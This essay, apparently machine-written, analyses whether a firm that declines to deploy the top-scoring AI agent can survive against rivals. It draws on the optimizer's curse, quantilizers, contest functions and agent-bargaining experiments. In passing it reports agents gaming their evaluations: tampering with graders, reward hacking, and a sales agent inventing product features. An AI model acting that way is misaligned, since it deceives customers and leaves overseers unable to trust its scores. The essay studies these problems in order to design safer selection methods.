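# Whether one principal's restraint in choosing AI agents survives competition from rivals

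## Choosing an AI agent without taking the top scorer

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, such as answering customers, negotiating prices or writing code. A buyer usually has several to choose from, and the obvious method is to test them and take the top scorer. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, note that organisations use public leaderboards of AI models this way. But the sensible choice may be different, because the top score may partly reflect luck, a trick that works only on the test, or conduct the buyer would never have approved. A cautious buyer can instead choose any agent that is good enough, draw at random from the best few, or choose by how the agents work. If a rival takes the top scorer, it is an open question whether the cautious buyer can stay cautious and still compete. The answer depends on several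 factors that people often fail to distinguish.

### Score, true value and competitive success

Suppose a firm that sells accounting software wants an AI sales agent, and twenty are on the market. The firm tests each agent in 200 conversations with prospective customers and records the share that end in a sale. A rival firm can choose from the same twenty agents and has seen the same figures.

The firm here is the *principal*, the person, firm or public body that chooses an agent to act on its behalf. An agent's *score* is the share of its conversations that end in a sale, and the *top performer* is the agent with the highest score. An agent's *true value* is its worth to the principal, counting everything the principal cares about, including refunds, reputation and staying within the law. *Competitive success* is whatever the market or contest rewards. *Restraint* is a deliberate policy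 of not simply deploying the top performer.

Agents can easily rank differently on score, true value and market share. Suppose Agent 7 closes a sale in 31 per cent of its conversations, more than any other agent, by promising a tax module that the product lacks, and many buyers later cancel. Agent 12 closes 28 per cent and its customers stay, so it has the higher true value despite its lower score. Neither measure settles which agent would win the most customers against a rival, because each customer in the trial spoke to only one agent, whereas real customers can talk to both firms and compare. Agent 4, a middling scorer that undercuts any price it hears, might then win most of the customers while earning little on each.

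*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in a simulated freight market. Nine kinds of negotiating program bargained over prices on behalf of shippers, who have goods to move, and carriers, who move them. A matching procedure then paired the two sides, and it could discard an agreed deal if one party had a better one elsewhere. One program had been trained only in isolated negotiations. Working for carriers, it beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them, its share of successful matches fell from 62 per cent to 16. A second program, trained against rivals, found a match more than 91 per cent of the time in every condition, but on the shippers' side it earned less than all eight competitors in two of the three conditions.

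### Why the top score misleads

Suppose all twenty sales agents are equally good, and each would close 25 per cent of its conversations in the long run. Over 200 conversations, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Most agents will score between 22 and 28 per cent, but the highest of the twenty scores will be, on average, nearly 31. A firm that expects the top scorer to keep performing at that level will be disappointed, even though each of the twenty scores was an unbiased estimate. The error comes from picking the highest score, which favours the luckiest agent. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

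The expected disappointment from choosing the top scorer grows with the number of candidates. For three equally good options it is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimating error, and for thirty it is about two, according to the online explainer *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The disappointment shrinks when the candidates differ in true value. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives a figure of 0.54 standard deviations for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. In that case, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 per cent of the time.

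Real leaderboards show the same thing. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, two models tied for the lead at 79.2 per cent, and Xu and colleagues attribute 0.9 points of that score to selection. The record rose thirteen times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. The test cannot determine the order of the leading thirteen of the 173 models.

If every score is equally noisy and the firm knows nothing else about the agents, the top scorer is still the best choice, but the firm should expect it to do worse than its score. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule, which in this case pulls all the scores toward the middle without changing their order. The order can change when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on the explainer gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately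 labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels may be off by as much as 19 either way, and the highest of the nine reads 60. A person who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

Vendors can create this kind of imbalance themselves. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how an organisation can test many private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and publish only the best. In a simulation, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one this way. If one vendor privately tries fifty versions of a sales agent and another enters only one, luck will inflate the first agent's score more.

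A high score can come from luck, but it can also come from a way of scoring that the principal did not intend. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives two examples. A program trained on the boat-racing game Coastrunners went in a small circle collecting the same boost and never finished the race, and simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Agents may also target the test itself. According to *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), OpenAI gave cybersecurity tasks to roughly 1,200 agents in the summer of 2026, and independent investigators found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

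For a firm with a rival, it matters a good deal which of these explanations is true. A rival gains nothing by taking an agent that scored well through luck or a trick that fools the trial, because neither will help it in the market. But the phantom tax module sells in the trial and may well sell in the market too, at least until customers cancel. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects this to be the general pattern. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will tend to do better.

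### Three forms of restraint

*Satisficing* means accepting the first candidate whose score passes a set threshold. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). His example is a person selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable and takes the first offer above it. Simon's main reason for not holding out for $25,000 is that offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A seller who knew the odds of every future offer could calculate the best acceptance price. Without that knowledge, the seller can start with a high threshold, then raise it when good offers come easily and lower it when they don't.

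That answer doesn't apply to the firm with twenty scores, since it sees all its offers at once. It could justify ignoring differences above the threshold only if they were poor evidence of true value. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of the research since Simon, concludes that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the probabilities are known but can be highly effective when they are not. The firm faces a mixture of the two, because it can calculate the sampling error in its trial but not the chance that an agent is gaming the trial.

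*Randomised selection* means drawing at random from a top fraction of the candidates. The formal version is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor devised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a way of making satisficing precise. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of options that its designer trusts, ranks the options by estimated value, keeps the top fraction *q*, and draws from that fraction in proportion to the original probabilities. No option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of a draw from that distribution.

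In the sales example, suppose one of the twenty agents would engage in misconduct that costs the firm $1 million in a lawsuit, and nobody knows which one. The expected cost is $50,000 if the firm picks at random from all twenty, and at most $200,000 if it picks at random from the top five (*q* = 1/4). Picking the top performer could cost the full $1 million, and probably would if the misconduct raises the agent's score.

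The guarantee is of little use if the starting pool is bad, for instance because every vendor has tuned its agent to the trial. Carey shows that it also requires a limit on how far an option's real merit can exceed its score. Without that limit, a few excellent options with low scores could make the pool look safe on average even though its top fraction is very bad. Taylor identified repetition as another weakness. A firm that makes a new random draw each month from a top five that includes the bad agent has a 93 per cent chance of deploying it at least once within a year.

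Carey also tested the method on three simulated control tasks and games in which the reward was a flawed stand-in for the real aim. In all three, quantilizers did better on the real aim than programs that maximised the stand-in. They clearly beat plain imitation of human players in one and did somewhat worse than it in the other two.

The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the concern that quantilizers may not be competitive, because a quantilizer gains only a little power over its starting distribution and needs a lot of computation to do so. Drawing from the top hundredth, for example, means generating about a hundred options. This is mostly not a problem for a buyer, who was going to test all twenty agents anyway. The essay also objects that choosing from a smaller top fraction raises the expected score but weakens the protection, and this does apply to the buyer.

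*Process-based selection* means choosing an agent by how its makers built it or how it works, and not by its results alone. *The spectrum* (2022), from Ought, a research organisation that works on AI-assisted reasoning, argues for this approach. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to rely on, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. If a principal can judge an AI system in the same way, there is no outcome measure for the system to game. The accounting firm would ask whether the vendor had rewarded the agent for closed sales alone, read a sample of its conversations, and check what stops it from inventing product features. The firm would probably still look at the scores, and Ought expects most real systems to fall between the process-based and outcome-based approaches.

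### The competitive objection

The case against restraint is a chain of three steps.

1. The restrained firm ends up with an agent that performs worse, at whatever the contest rewards, than the one its rival deploys.
2. The worse agent costs the firm ground: customers, revenue, and the money to buy the next agent.
3. The lost ground ends the restraint. Either the firm abandons it in order to survive, or the firm goes under and its restraint goes with it.

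This version of the argument doesn't require anyone to be reckless. One maximising rival is enough to start it, and any agent the careful firm declines remains available to that rival. Hendrycks argues that companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents they can get in order to beat their rivals, and that competition will weed out those who resist. The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that those who yield to competitive pressure will eventually displace those who don't. Ought, which favours restraint, still accepts part of the argument's first step. It grants that optimising for results will almost always win on any single metric, and that systems trained this way have already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing.

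Still, each step can fail. The first fails when the score poorly predicts performance in the contest, as it did for the freight negotiator that had only bargained in isolation. It nearly fails when the leading candidates are too close to tell apart, though how much restraint usually gives up has to be measured.

The second step depends on how competition divides the rewards. A slightly worse sales agent may lose the firm a few customers or nearly all of them. It also depends on which agents rivals have deployed. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that one type of agent may work best alongside its own kind while another does well by exploiting that type, and it treats which types competition favours as an open question in economics.

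As for the third step, a firm with loyal customers or large reserves can stay behind its rivals for years. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies the intensity of selection, roughly how quickly users and developers drop the less successful agents, as crucial to predicting what survives. The maximiser may also be the one that fails. In a model that Brennan and colleagues analyse, copies of an agent face a series of rounds, of which four in five reward completing the task and the rest reward proper conduct. Any copy that makes the wrong choice leaves no successors. A copy that always chooses the task is right 80 per cent of the time, but a population of such copies dies out in the first round that rewards conduct. A population that splits 80 to 20 between task and conduct grows fastest in the long run, although each member is right only 68 per cent of the time. The assumptions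 are extreme, and milder ones change the best split. But the model's logic is not far-fetched if every firm that deployed Agent 7 faces the regulator in the same year.

Outside rules can also help a principal's restraint survive competition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability and coordination among the things that can keep competition from eroding safety. Industry standards, official lists of permitted agents and common procurement rules might also help.

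*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance (how well a system does the relevant tasks compared with its competitors), cost (how cheaply it can be built and run) and date (how soon it can be ready). Competition in each is more intense the more that being ahead in it helps to win. All twenty sales agents are already on sale, so a firm that passes over the top performer mainly risks a disadvantage in performance. Satisficing might even save the firm time and money if it tests the agents one by one and stops at the first that passes. Process-based selection can hurt in all three respects, because someone has to inspect the agents, and agents built for inspection may cost more or arrive later.

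Kokotajlo considers the worry that AI systems willing to cut ethical corners will outcompete those that aren't, which is closely related to the competitive objection. Kokotajlo suggests that the gains from cutting corners are plausibly small, and if so, the worry applies only where competition on performance and cost is extremely intense. But the careful side is worse off the longer the competition lasts. Luck can swamp a small difference in quality over a short contest, but the difference matters more over a long one. The accounting firm may have little to fear from its rival this quarter but more over ten years on the same terms.

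## How much performance restraint gives up

The competitive objection begins with the claim that a restrained principal ends up with a worse agent than its rival. The loss depends on how far the chosen agent's score falls below the top score and how much of that difference reflects real performance. Under standard assumptions, both are easy to estimate and the loss is fairly small, but this result depends heavily on those assumptions.

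### Twenty candidates

Suppose the scores of the accounting firm's twenty agents follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It is convenient to measure each score in standard deviations above the average agent, so that an agent at 1.0 beats about 84 per cent of agents. The expected top score is then

20 ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)¹⁹ φ(*x*) d*x*,

where φ is the height of the bell curve at *x* and Φ is the share of the curve below *x*. The integral weights each score by the chance that one agent lands on it and the other nineteen land below. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general version for any rank.

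According to a University of Washington table, the five best of twenty agents have expected scores of 1.87, 1.41, 1.13, 0.92 and 0.75. A firm that draws at random from these five expects their average, 1.21, which is 0.65 less than it would expect from the top performer. A draw from the best three gives up only 0.40 and a draw from the best two 0.23, but, as with the quantilizer, a narrower draw also protects less. The loss grows slowly with the size of the market. With thirty agents, a draw from the best six gives up 0.69.

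A satisficing firm might accept the first agent that scores above 1.0. It expects a score of 1.53, the average of the bell curve above that cutoff, so it gives up 0.34. This rule does better than the five-way draw because only about three agents in twenty usually pass. The firm can also stop early, after testing about six agents on average.

That figure excludes the 3 per cent of cases in which none of the twenty passes and the firm needs another plan. In the remaining cases the top score averages 1.90, so the like-for-like gap is closer to 0.38.

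### From score to true value

Choosing an agent with a lower score reduces the firm's expected true value only to the extent that score and true value are correlated. If the relation is linear and both are measured in standard deviations from their means, an agent's expected true value is its score multiplied by the correlation. The rest of its true value is unrelated to the score, so it averages zero whichever scores the firm prefers. The expected loss from restraint is therefore the gap in scores multiplied by the correlation.

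| Selection rule | Expected score | Gap | Loss at correlation 0.9 | Loss at 0.7 | Loss at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top performer | 1.87 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First agent above 1.0 | 1.53 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Random draw from best five | 1.21 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Random draw from all twenty | 0 | 1.87 | 1.68 | 1.31 | 0.93 |

Employers use the same calculation to value hiring tests. In the Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser model, which software by Goebl and Jones implements, the expected performance of the people hired is their average test score times the correlation between test and performance. To express this in money, employers multiply it by the value of one standard deviation of performance. If one standard deviation of true value is worth 10 per cent of an average agent's output and the correlation is 0.7, the five-way draw gives up about 4.6 per cent of average output,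 and the threshold rule about 2.4 per cent.

The correlation depends partly on how well the firm tests. Suppose the agents' long-run closing rates have a standard deviation of three percentage points, and the closing rate is all the firm cares about. A trial of 200 conversations per agent adds about three points of random error, which puts the correlation at 0.7. With 70 conversations it would be 0.5, and with 800 it would be 0.9. So restraint gives up little when the test is poor, and more as the test improves. If the firm also cares about refunds and its reputation, which the trial does not measure, the correlation will usually be lower and restraint will give up less.

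Real scores needn't follow a bell curve. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading models have similar scores. Xu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the benchmark's tasks and ranked the models each time. The two models tied for first in the original ranking came first in only 30.5 and 29.0 per cent of the new rankings, and the third-placed model came first in 26.4 per cent. In 12 of the 14 benchmarks they examined, the test could not separate the leader from at least one other model. A principal who picks at random within such a group probably gives up very little performance.

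On the other hand, one agent may be far ahead because it really is better. If nineteen agents close 25 per cent of their conversations and one closes 35 per cent, choosing at random from the best five gives up an average of eight percentage points compared with choosing the best agent.

### An inflated score can still belong to the best agent

The optimizer's curse does not by itself make the top scorer the wrong choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that when a decision-maker uses a randomised experiment to choose the best treatment, their regret depends only on which treatment they choose, not on how much they overestimated it.

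*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) provides a good test of whether caution helps when scores are badly inflated. Hu and Tang had language models improve their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, tested them on a fixed set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang then measured real accuracy on another 600 questions that the loop never used. The final score overstated real accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

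Hu and Tang then tried more cautious rules for accepting a rewrite, and none of them beat keeping the best-scoring one. With 16 test questions, one rule chose a rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points behind on average, and a Bayesian rule with a prior from pilot runs ended 2.1 points behind. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. A conventional significance test did much worse, losing 7.4 and 12.3 points with two models on a question-sorting task. A larger test did help on that task. Moving from 16 questions to 256 raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 points to 24.2, though it made no clear difference on a set of maths problems.

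These rules decide whether to replace an instruction already in use, so they resemble a high threshold more than a random draw. More broadly, the experiments here and below select a model's answers, actions or edits, so applying their results to the choice of an agent is an inference. The statistics of selection are the same, but a buyer chooses once, among perhaps twenty products from different makers, while these programs choose thousands of times among candidates from a single model.

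### Choosing by process

The same arithmetic applies to process-based selection. Suppose the firm's engineers inspect all twenty agents, rate how each was built and how it works, and choose the one with the highest rating. If the ratings are normally distributed, the chosen agent's expected true value is 1.87 times the correlation between rating and true value. The firm beats a rival that chooses by score whenever that correlation is higher than the score's. If the score's correlation is 0.7, the firm gains 0.19 standard deviations over the rival when the rating's correlation is 0.8 and loses 0.37 when it is 0.5.

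Inspection is slow, so the firm may be able to inspect only a few agents. The best of five has an expected rating of 1.16 instead of 1.87. To make up for the smaller pool, the ratings would need a correlation 1.6 times that of the scores. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the ratings would need 0.8, which is demanding. If the scores have a correlation of 0.7, the ratings would need a correlation above 1, which is impossible.

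A firm can also use both kinds of evidence. If scores correlate with true value at 0.7 and ratings at 0.5, and their errors are unrelated, the best combination of the two correlates at about 0.75. A firm that adds inspection to its sales trial should therefore end up with a slightly better agent than a rival that uses only the trial.

Nobody seems to have measured how well inspection predicts the true value of AI agents, so these correlations are only illustrations. There is some reason to doubt that the real ones are high. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of programs that grade a model's reasoning step by step, which found that corrupted steps could keep a high grade if they were fluent. A vendor who knows what the inspectors look for could presumably exploit the same weakness.

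### When the top score is the least reliable

The correlation formula assumes that an extra point of score is worth as much at the top of the ranking as in the middle. If it is worth less at the top, restraint gives up less performance than the formula predicts, and can even improve performance.

Gui and colleagues analyse best-of-N selection, in which a program generates N candidate answers and returns the one with the highest score. They assume that each score is the answer's true value, which has an upper limit, plus an independent random error. As N grows, the effect on the expected true value of the selected answer depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are normally distributed, it climbs towards the limit. With Laplace errors, which are large more often, it levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme much more often than normal errors, it eventually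 falls back to the expected true value of a randomly chosen answer.

An extreme score has two possible explanations. Suppose an agent scores six points above average. The agent might be one point better than average with an error of five, or it might be average with an error of six. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, an error of six is about 245 times rarer than an error of five, so the agent is probably better than average. If errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's *t* with two degrees of freedom, an error of six is about 60 per cent as likely as an error of five, so the score does little to distinguish the two explanations.

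The problem can be worse if errors are larger for bad agents than for good ones. For example, careful sales agents might get similar results in every trial, while reckless ones do very well or very badly depending on whether customers catch their bluffs. The highest of the twenty scores will then often belong to a reckless agent. Gui and colleagues show that when errors differ in this way, taking the top scorer from a large enough pool can be worse than choosing at random, even if the errors are bell-shaped.

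A fault that affects only the top share δ of possible scores has little effect until there are about 1/δ candidates. With twenty candidates, the highest scorer falls in the faulty range 18 per cent of the time if that range is the top 1 per cent of scores, and 64 per cent of the time if it is the top 5 per cent.

Restraint can raise the expected true value of the chosen agent if one of the twenty agents may have learned to game the trial. Suppose a gaming agent would take first place but have a true value two standard deviations below average, while the other agents behave as in the table, with a correlation of 0.7. If the gaming agent is present, the firm that takes the top scorer gets −2, while the firm that draws from the best five gets the bad agent a fifth of the time and averages about +0.33. If the gaming agent is absent, the draw gives up 0.46. The draw therefore has the higher expected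 true value if the chance of a gaming agent is above about 16 per cent. The threshold rule gives up less when there is no gaming agent and needs a chance of only about 10 per cent. If the gaming agent's true value is average, the draw needs a chance of about 39 per cent.

So the case for restraint depends heavily on how likely gaming is and how much harm it does. A second trial can help the firm find out, but only if the error changes between trials. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated fifty firms, each equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, in a market that replaced the worst-performing tenth every period. When each firm kept its initial luck for life and luck was heavy-tailed, the skilled share rose at first and then fell back close to half, because only extremely lucky firms survived for long. When luck changed every period, the skilled share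 kept rising, even with heavy tails. Similarly, testing the leading agents on new customers will expose an agent that was merely lucky, but not one that games the trial the same way every time.

### Experiments with softer selection

Several experiments have tested soft best-of-N, a gentler alternative to taking the top-scoring candidate. It picks a candidate at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with the candidate's score. A single setting adjusts the method from a uniform draw to always taking the top scorer.

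Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, began with an artificial case. They had a language model write 60,000 responses to one prompt and gave each a score and a true value. The two agreed except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true value. Even when only the top 5 per cent were mis-scored in this way, well-tuned soft selection gave a true value about 10 per cent higher than always taking the highest-scoring response, once there were about 50 candidates to choose from, which is more than the accounting firm has.

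Another, more realistic test used small scoring models that learned from the preferences of a larger model, which stood in for the truth. In cases where taking the top score eventually made results worse, soft selection reached the best attainable result and avoided the decline. The best setting was to choose uniformly at random when the scoring model was wrong throughout. But the method needs a sample of true values to find the right setting exactly, and a buyer may get those only after deploying an agent.

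*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) presents a method that is meant to work without true values. For each prompt, it estimates the shape of the upper end of the scores and selects more cautiously when many candidates score near the maximum. The paper compares this method with bolder and more cautious fixed rules on maths problems, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, with up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the bold rules began to lose true value and the most cautious rule stopped improving early, while the adaptive rule avoided both problems.

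A buyer who tries to judge the right amount of caution from the scores in this way faces two obstacles. Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores poorly predicted where best-of-N fails, whereas measures that compared scores with true outcomes predicted it well, but they did not test the *Best-of-Tails* method itself.

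In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested soft selection on a simulated robot arm. At each step the robot's model proposed 75 possible movements, and a checking program predicted where each would lead and scored it for safety and progress. They deliberately added errors to the checker. They ran 60 tasks ten times each and counted the runs in which the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

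Without a checker, the robot finished safely in 43.8 per cent of runs. When the checker assumed that the arm responded too weakly to commands, always taking the top score raised this to 48.7 per cent, and moderately soft selection raised it to 53.0. When the checker assumed too strong a response, the figures were 47.8 and 52.2. With random errors in the predicted positions of objects, soft selection added only about one percentage point. Very soft selection lost most of the gain from the checker.

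The improvements of about four points are encouraging but not firm. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of nearly three points, and the researchers tried several settings. The settings that worked best for the two response errors also strongly favored the top-scoring movement. A movement that scored half a typical spread below the top was at most a fiftieth as likely to be chosen, so the choice was random only among near-ties. A random draw from the best five of twenty agents favors the top much less, since it is as likely to pick the fifth agent, 1.1 standard deviations below the top, as the first.

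Gui and colleagues checked how often choosing the top-scoring answer backfires, using 65 combinations of scoring model and task, with 32 answers to each question. In six combinations, all of which involved writing code, the answers in the top eighth by score were worse than average. In three of those six, picking the top-scoring of the 32 answers did clearly worse than picking at random, by 8 to 17 percentage points. Limiting the number of candidates where a separate half of the data suggested it improved results by 9 points in the six bad cases, but by less than 1 point on average over all 65. If the choice of agents works similarly, restraint will usually give up a little performance but occasionally prevent a large loss.

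### When rivals compete on the score

So far the loss has been measured in true value, but rivals may compete on the score itself. A company might sell a coding product built on somebody else's AI agent to customers who compare products by the agent's published score. If it draws from the best five agents, it gives up the full 0.65 standard deviations in that score. Its customers don't care that the score has a correlation of only 0.5 with true value, or that the top performer gamed the benchmark. Even a small gap can matter if customers only want the leader. Xu and colleagues put the median record-setting improvement on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 at only 0.8 percentage points.

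Most markets probably fall somewhere between rewarding the score and rewarding true value. The formula still gives the competitive loss if it uses the correlation between the score and competitive success. Where conduct like the phantom tax module wins sales, scores might correlate at 0.9 with sales but at only 0.5 with true value. The firm would then give up 0.59 standard deviations of sales by using the five-way draw, but only 0.33 standard deviations of true value. If the top scorer is a bad agent, the restrained firm can have the better agent and still lose customers.

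## How a performance gap turns into lost ground

A firm whose agent performs 5 per cent worse than its rival's may lose almost no customers or almost all of them, depending on how strongly the market responds to small differences and whether losses in one period make it harder to compete in the next.

### Contest sensitivity

Economists describe this kind of competition with a contest function, which converts the competitors' performances into their chances of winning a prize or their shares of it. The most widely used version comes from Gordon Tullock's 1980 work on lobbying. If the restrained firm's performance is *x* and its rival's is *y*, the restrained firm's share is

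*x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ).

The exponent *r* is the *contest sensitivity*. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, explain how the formula can arise when each side's performance is multiplied by a random shock and the side with the higher result wins. When *r* is small, the shocks vary so much that they outweigh the difference in performance, and when *r* is zero, chance alone decides the contest. As *r* grows without limit, the better performer takes everything.

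The table applies the formula to the restrained firm from the previous section, at a correlation of 0.7. The gaps are slightly smaller than the 2.4 and 4.6 per cent given there, because they compare the firm's agent with the top performer instead of the average one.

| Gap behind the rival's agent | Share at *r* = 1 | Share at *r* = 10 | Share at *r* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (first agent above 1.0) | 49.5% | 44.7% | 25.7% |
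| 4.1% (random draw from best five) | 49.0% | 39.7% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 48.7% | 37.5% | 7.1% |

When two otherwise equal firms differ slightly in performance, each 1 per cent of the gap lowers the weaker firm's share by about *r*/4 percentage points. At *r* = 1 that is a quarter of a point, which most firms would never notice. At *r* = 50 the approximation is no longer accurate, because the weaker firm has little share left to lose.

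The row for the random draw is calculated as if the average gap were certain, but one time in five the firm draws the same agent as its rival and splits the market evenly. Averaging the firm's share across the five agents instead raises its expected share at *r* = 50 from 11 per cent to about 17. When the contest is very sensitive, a firm that draws at random therefore either matches its rival or loses nearly the whole market.

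A firm that lags behind loses a larger fraction of its even share when it has more rivals. With ten firms, the denominator is the sum of all ten performances, each raised to the power *r*. If nine firms deploy the top performer and the tenth is 5 per cent behind, the tenth gets 6.2 per cent of the market at *r* = 10 instead of an even 10 per cent. It has lost 38 per cent of its even share, compared with 25 per cent against a single rival.

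### Where sensitivity is low and where it is high

Some of the clearest estimates of *r* come from sport. *A Derivation of the Pythagorean Won-Loss Formula in Baseball* gives an exponent of about 1.82 for predicting a baseball team's record from the runs it scores and allows. A team that scores 5 per cent fewer runs than it allows should win 47.7 per cent of its games. In professional basketball the exponent is about 14, and a team with the same 5 per cent deficit should win only 33 per cent. Basketball has many more scoring chances per game, so luck is more likely to cancel out.

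The same thing happens in business when a buyer adds up many results before awarding a contract. If 1,000 customers each buy from one of two firms' sales agents, with *r* = 1 and a 5 per cent gap, the weaker firm gets 48.7 per cent of the sales. But if a retail chain runs the same 1,000 comparisons and gives its whole contract to the firm that wins the most, the weaker firm gets the contract only about 21 per cent of the time, as it would in a single comparison with *r* = 26.

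Sensitivity should therefore be low where customers buy separately, compare little and find it hard to switch. This is probably true of accounting software, since a customer who changes supplier has to move years of records. Sensitivity should be high in auctions where the best bid wins the whole contract, in financial trading where the fastest order gets the trade, and on websites that rank sellers by price. One online seller of computer memory got most of its customers through such a website. Economists estimated that a 1 per cent price rise would cut sales of its cheapest modules by 20 per cent or more. For a firm with a small market share, this corresponds to an *r* of at least 20, if a lower price counts as better performance.

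AI agents may change *r*. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect agents that shop for consumers to resist uninformative advertising and consistently send business to better or cheaper products. That would make markets more sensitive. But they point out that many economists wrongly expected the internet to eliminate price differences. Agents that understand their users' tastes may make products less interchangeable, and firms may respond to clever shoppers by making prices harder to compare.

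Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated a market of seven AI systems that answered factual questions. Ten simulated users chose among the systems, and each shifted towards those that had given them correct answers. If market share had been proportional to benchmark score, as at *r* = 1, the best system would have had 28.9 per cent. It took 57.8 per cent when it was in the market from the start and 36.0 per cent when it entered halfway through. The Tullock formula gives these two shares when *r* is about 2.7 and 1.4 respectively.

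Those values are low, but factors other than quality also affected market share. Two systems scored almost the same on the benchmark, at 27.7 and 27.6. After the best system entered late, the higher-scoring one of the two had 5.6 per cent of the market and the other had 11.6 per cent. With only ten users, early luck could easily have caused this difference. If real markets behave this way, a firm choosing among nearly equal agents may be hurt more by a bad start than by picking a slightly worse agent.

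Good estimates of *r* outside sport are rare. Jia and colleagues report that the theoretical literature on contest functions is rich but the empirical literature is small, partly because researchers can seldom observe effort directly. They also report that the leading formulas are practically indistinguishable with available data. A firm can at least check its own sales records to see how many customers it gained or lost the last time its product became slightly better or worse than its rival's.

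### Strong and weak agents at the bargaining table

Experiments in which agents bargain with one another measure more directly what people lose by having a weaker agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) ran such an experiment with real people and real goods. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

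Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Agents in one of the all-Opus markets made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants then exchanged the goods as agreed in those deals. Participants did not know which market was real, or how the four differed, until they had completed a survey.

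Opus, the stronger model, did better than Haiku. In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. Across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is 12 to 13 per cent of the mean price of $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates are somewhat uncertain because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have found better opportunities. An item was also about seven percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but this result fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

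Instructions to bargain aggressively did not make up for a weaker model. They had no significant effect on whether items sold or on how much buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices.

The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. A restrained principal who doesn't notice a loss will feel no pressure to abandon restraint, although the loss still reduces the money available for the next agent. A firm would probably notice sooner, because it can compare its sales with earlier quarters.

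*Project Deal* probably overstates how much a firm loses through restraint, because it compares a leading model with a much smaller one. A firm that draws from the best five of twenty agents is choosing among agents closer in ability. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) probably overstates the loss too, because it compares a strong agent, DeepSeek-R1, with three older or smaller models in bargaining over cars, electronics and houses. When selling to a strong buyer, the weak agents got prices 9.5 per cent lower on average than the strong agent did. Their profits were lower by a larger percentage, because the goods cost the same whatever price the agent gets. When buying from a strong seller, the weak agents paid about 2 per cent more than the strong agent did.

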